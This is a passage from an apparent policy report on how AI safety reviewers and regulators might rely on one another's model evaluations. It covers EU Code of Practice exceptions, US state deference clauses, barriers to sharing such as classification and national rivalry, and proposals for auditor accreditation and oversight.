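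Those differences are fairly modest for so much work. But by 2020 the FAA was also checking the aircraft very carefully, so EASA had less left to find. The same independent review would probably have been far more useful in 2017, before the first certification.

AI models also change after outside reviewers have tested them, as GPT-5.5 did. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, retraining a model or giving it new tools could end another body's right to rely on the old tests. A body that relies on another's review should also ask who ran the tests, since an agency's report may summarise the developer's own tests.

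### What the EU Code and state laws accept

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework for managing serious risks. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, also commits signatories to using independent external evaluators in addition to their own testing. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

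The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed for the risk in question. The second is when it searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The exception for similar models saves work but is the riskier of the two, because a new version of a familiar system can bring new dangers, as the 737 MAX did even though regulators had known the aircraft's earlier versions since the 1960s.

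The Code sets qualifications for evaluators instead of naming bodies, so a test by UK AISI could presumably count. The developer would then not have to repeat the test, as long as the AI Office could see enough of the British results to judge them.

Differences between developers' frameworks make it harder for one body to rely on another's review. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%, partly because the frameworks used vague phrases such as "as appropriate". If a framework is vague, a foreign government can't rely much on an auditor's confirmation that the company follows it.

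American states have clauses that let federal rules stand in for some of their own:

| Law or bill | What can stand in | Duties covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates | "critical safety incident reporting" |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Incident reporting, "catastrophic risk mitigation, and independent third-party audits" |
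| A separate Illinois bill | Agreement to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, or a qualifying agreement with a federal agency | The safety and security protocol |

California "may" designate federal standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, according to the text on Counsel Stack, while Illinois "must" designate them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that chooses the federal route in Illinois complies with state law only as far as it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates state law (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The separate Illinois bill, on the General Assembly website, would accept much more. New York revised its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, but a developer should check the final text before assuming that it defers to federal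 rules in the same way.

California and Illinois accept equivalent rules in place of their own, but not a reviewer's results, so a favorable report from CAISI would not excuse a developer from either state's duties. The NSA-led framework is unlikely to qualify while it is secret, because a state can't easily show that a document it hasn't read is equivalent to its own law.

### What stops reviewers from sharing

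**Classification.** CAISI staff without security clearances can't read the details of a classified hacking benchmark, and a British tester would need American permission to see them. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies in July. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details could help attackers but argues that the government could protect those details in a more targeted way.

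This kind of secrecy can keep CAISI from seeing the evidence but not from learning the verdict. An official can tell CAISI that the NSA was happy with a model without sharing any logs. CAISI then has a reason to copy the NSA's verdict but can't check it for mistakes. If the evidence has to stay secret, it would often be better to withhold the verdict too until CAISI has recorded its own.

Most testers can't compel developers to share confidential information, so they depend on developers' trust. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, warns that an institute that shares too widely could lose access to this information. She would share evaluation standards and software freely. She considers results from before a model's release among the most sensitive information and would share them with particular allies at most,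 but reviewers need those results for the pooled stage. She also warns that institutes that avoid all duplication could end up with a research "monoculture".

Brundage and colleagues note that hired evaluators usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. A standard clause in these contracts could let evaluators show their results to named review bodies. The developer already receives most of the reports, so it could also circulate them once every team has recorded a verdict. It might be tempted to leave out the least favorable one, so the lead should keep a list of the teams testing the model.

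Reviewers don't have to share every finding with everyone. The Canadian department distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details of a jailbreak to fix it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly divides reporting on biological tests into public, trusted-expert and private tiers. Companies have an interest in a large private tier, but dangerous laboratory details do belong there.

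**National rivalry.** Governments want to be first to know what a model can do, as the dispute over British access showed. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. That is normal for a government agency, but it gives partners some reason to wonder what CAISI is holding back. The United States isn't on the published participant lists for the two later joint tests, though it remains a member and hosted a meeting in December 2025.

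### Deciding whose review deserves reliance

A body that wants to rely on another's review should be able to see how the other team worked. The Canadian post sets a sensible minimum for disclosure: the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends withholding some test questions so that developers can't train models on them. This makes a test harder for outsiders to repeat, but a trusted second team could get the questions privately.

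Accreditation, a formal check that a reviewer is competent, would help with little-known bodies. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. Separate endorsements would suit AI because a firm that is excellent at jailbreaks may know little about viruses. But accreditation can't show that a firm reviewed a particular model well.

Repeating some of a reviewer's work can reveal poor reviews, as back-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat did. Suppose a reviewer does poor work on 20% of models. Repeating five of its reviews would give a 67% chance of including at least one bad one, and repeating ten would give 89%. But five developers may release only about 15 frontier models a year in total, so repeating that many reviews would mean redoing a large share of the work. Rerunning a random sample of tasks from every review would take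 less work, but it would miss dangers that the original tests weren't designed to find.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or audit AI. Those organisations would gain from more demand for audits, but they would also face inspections, so the proposal is not simply self-serving.

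The overseer might forgive bad work rather than use that power, because there are so few capable testing firms that removing one could leave hardly anyone to test for a risk such as loss of control. It could instead suspend a firm for one kind of test, or have a second team repeat the firm's next few reviews in full. The overseer should also let auditors choose their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that they don't all miss the same problems.
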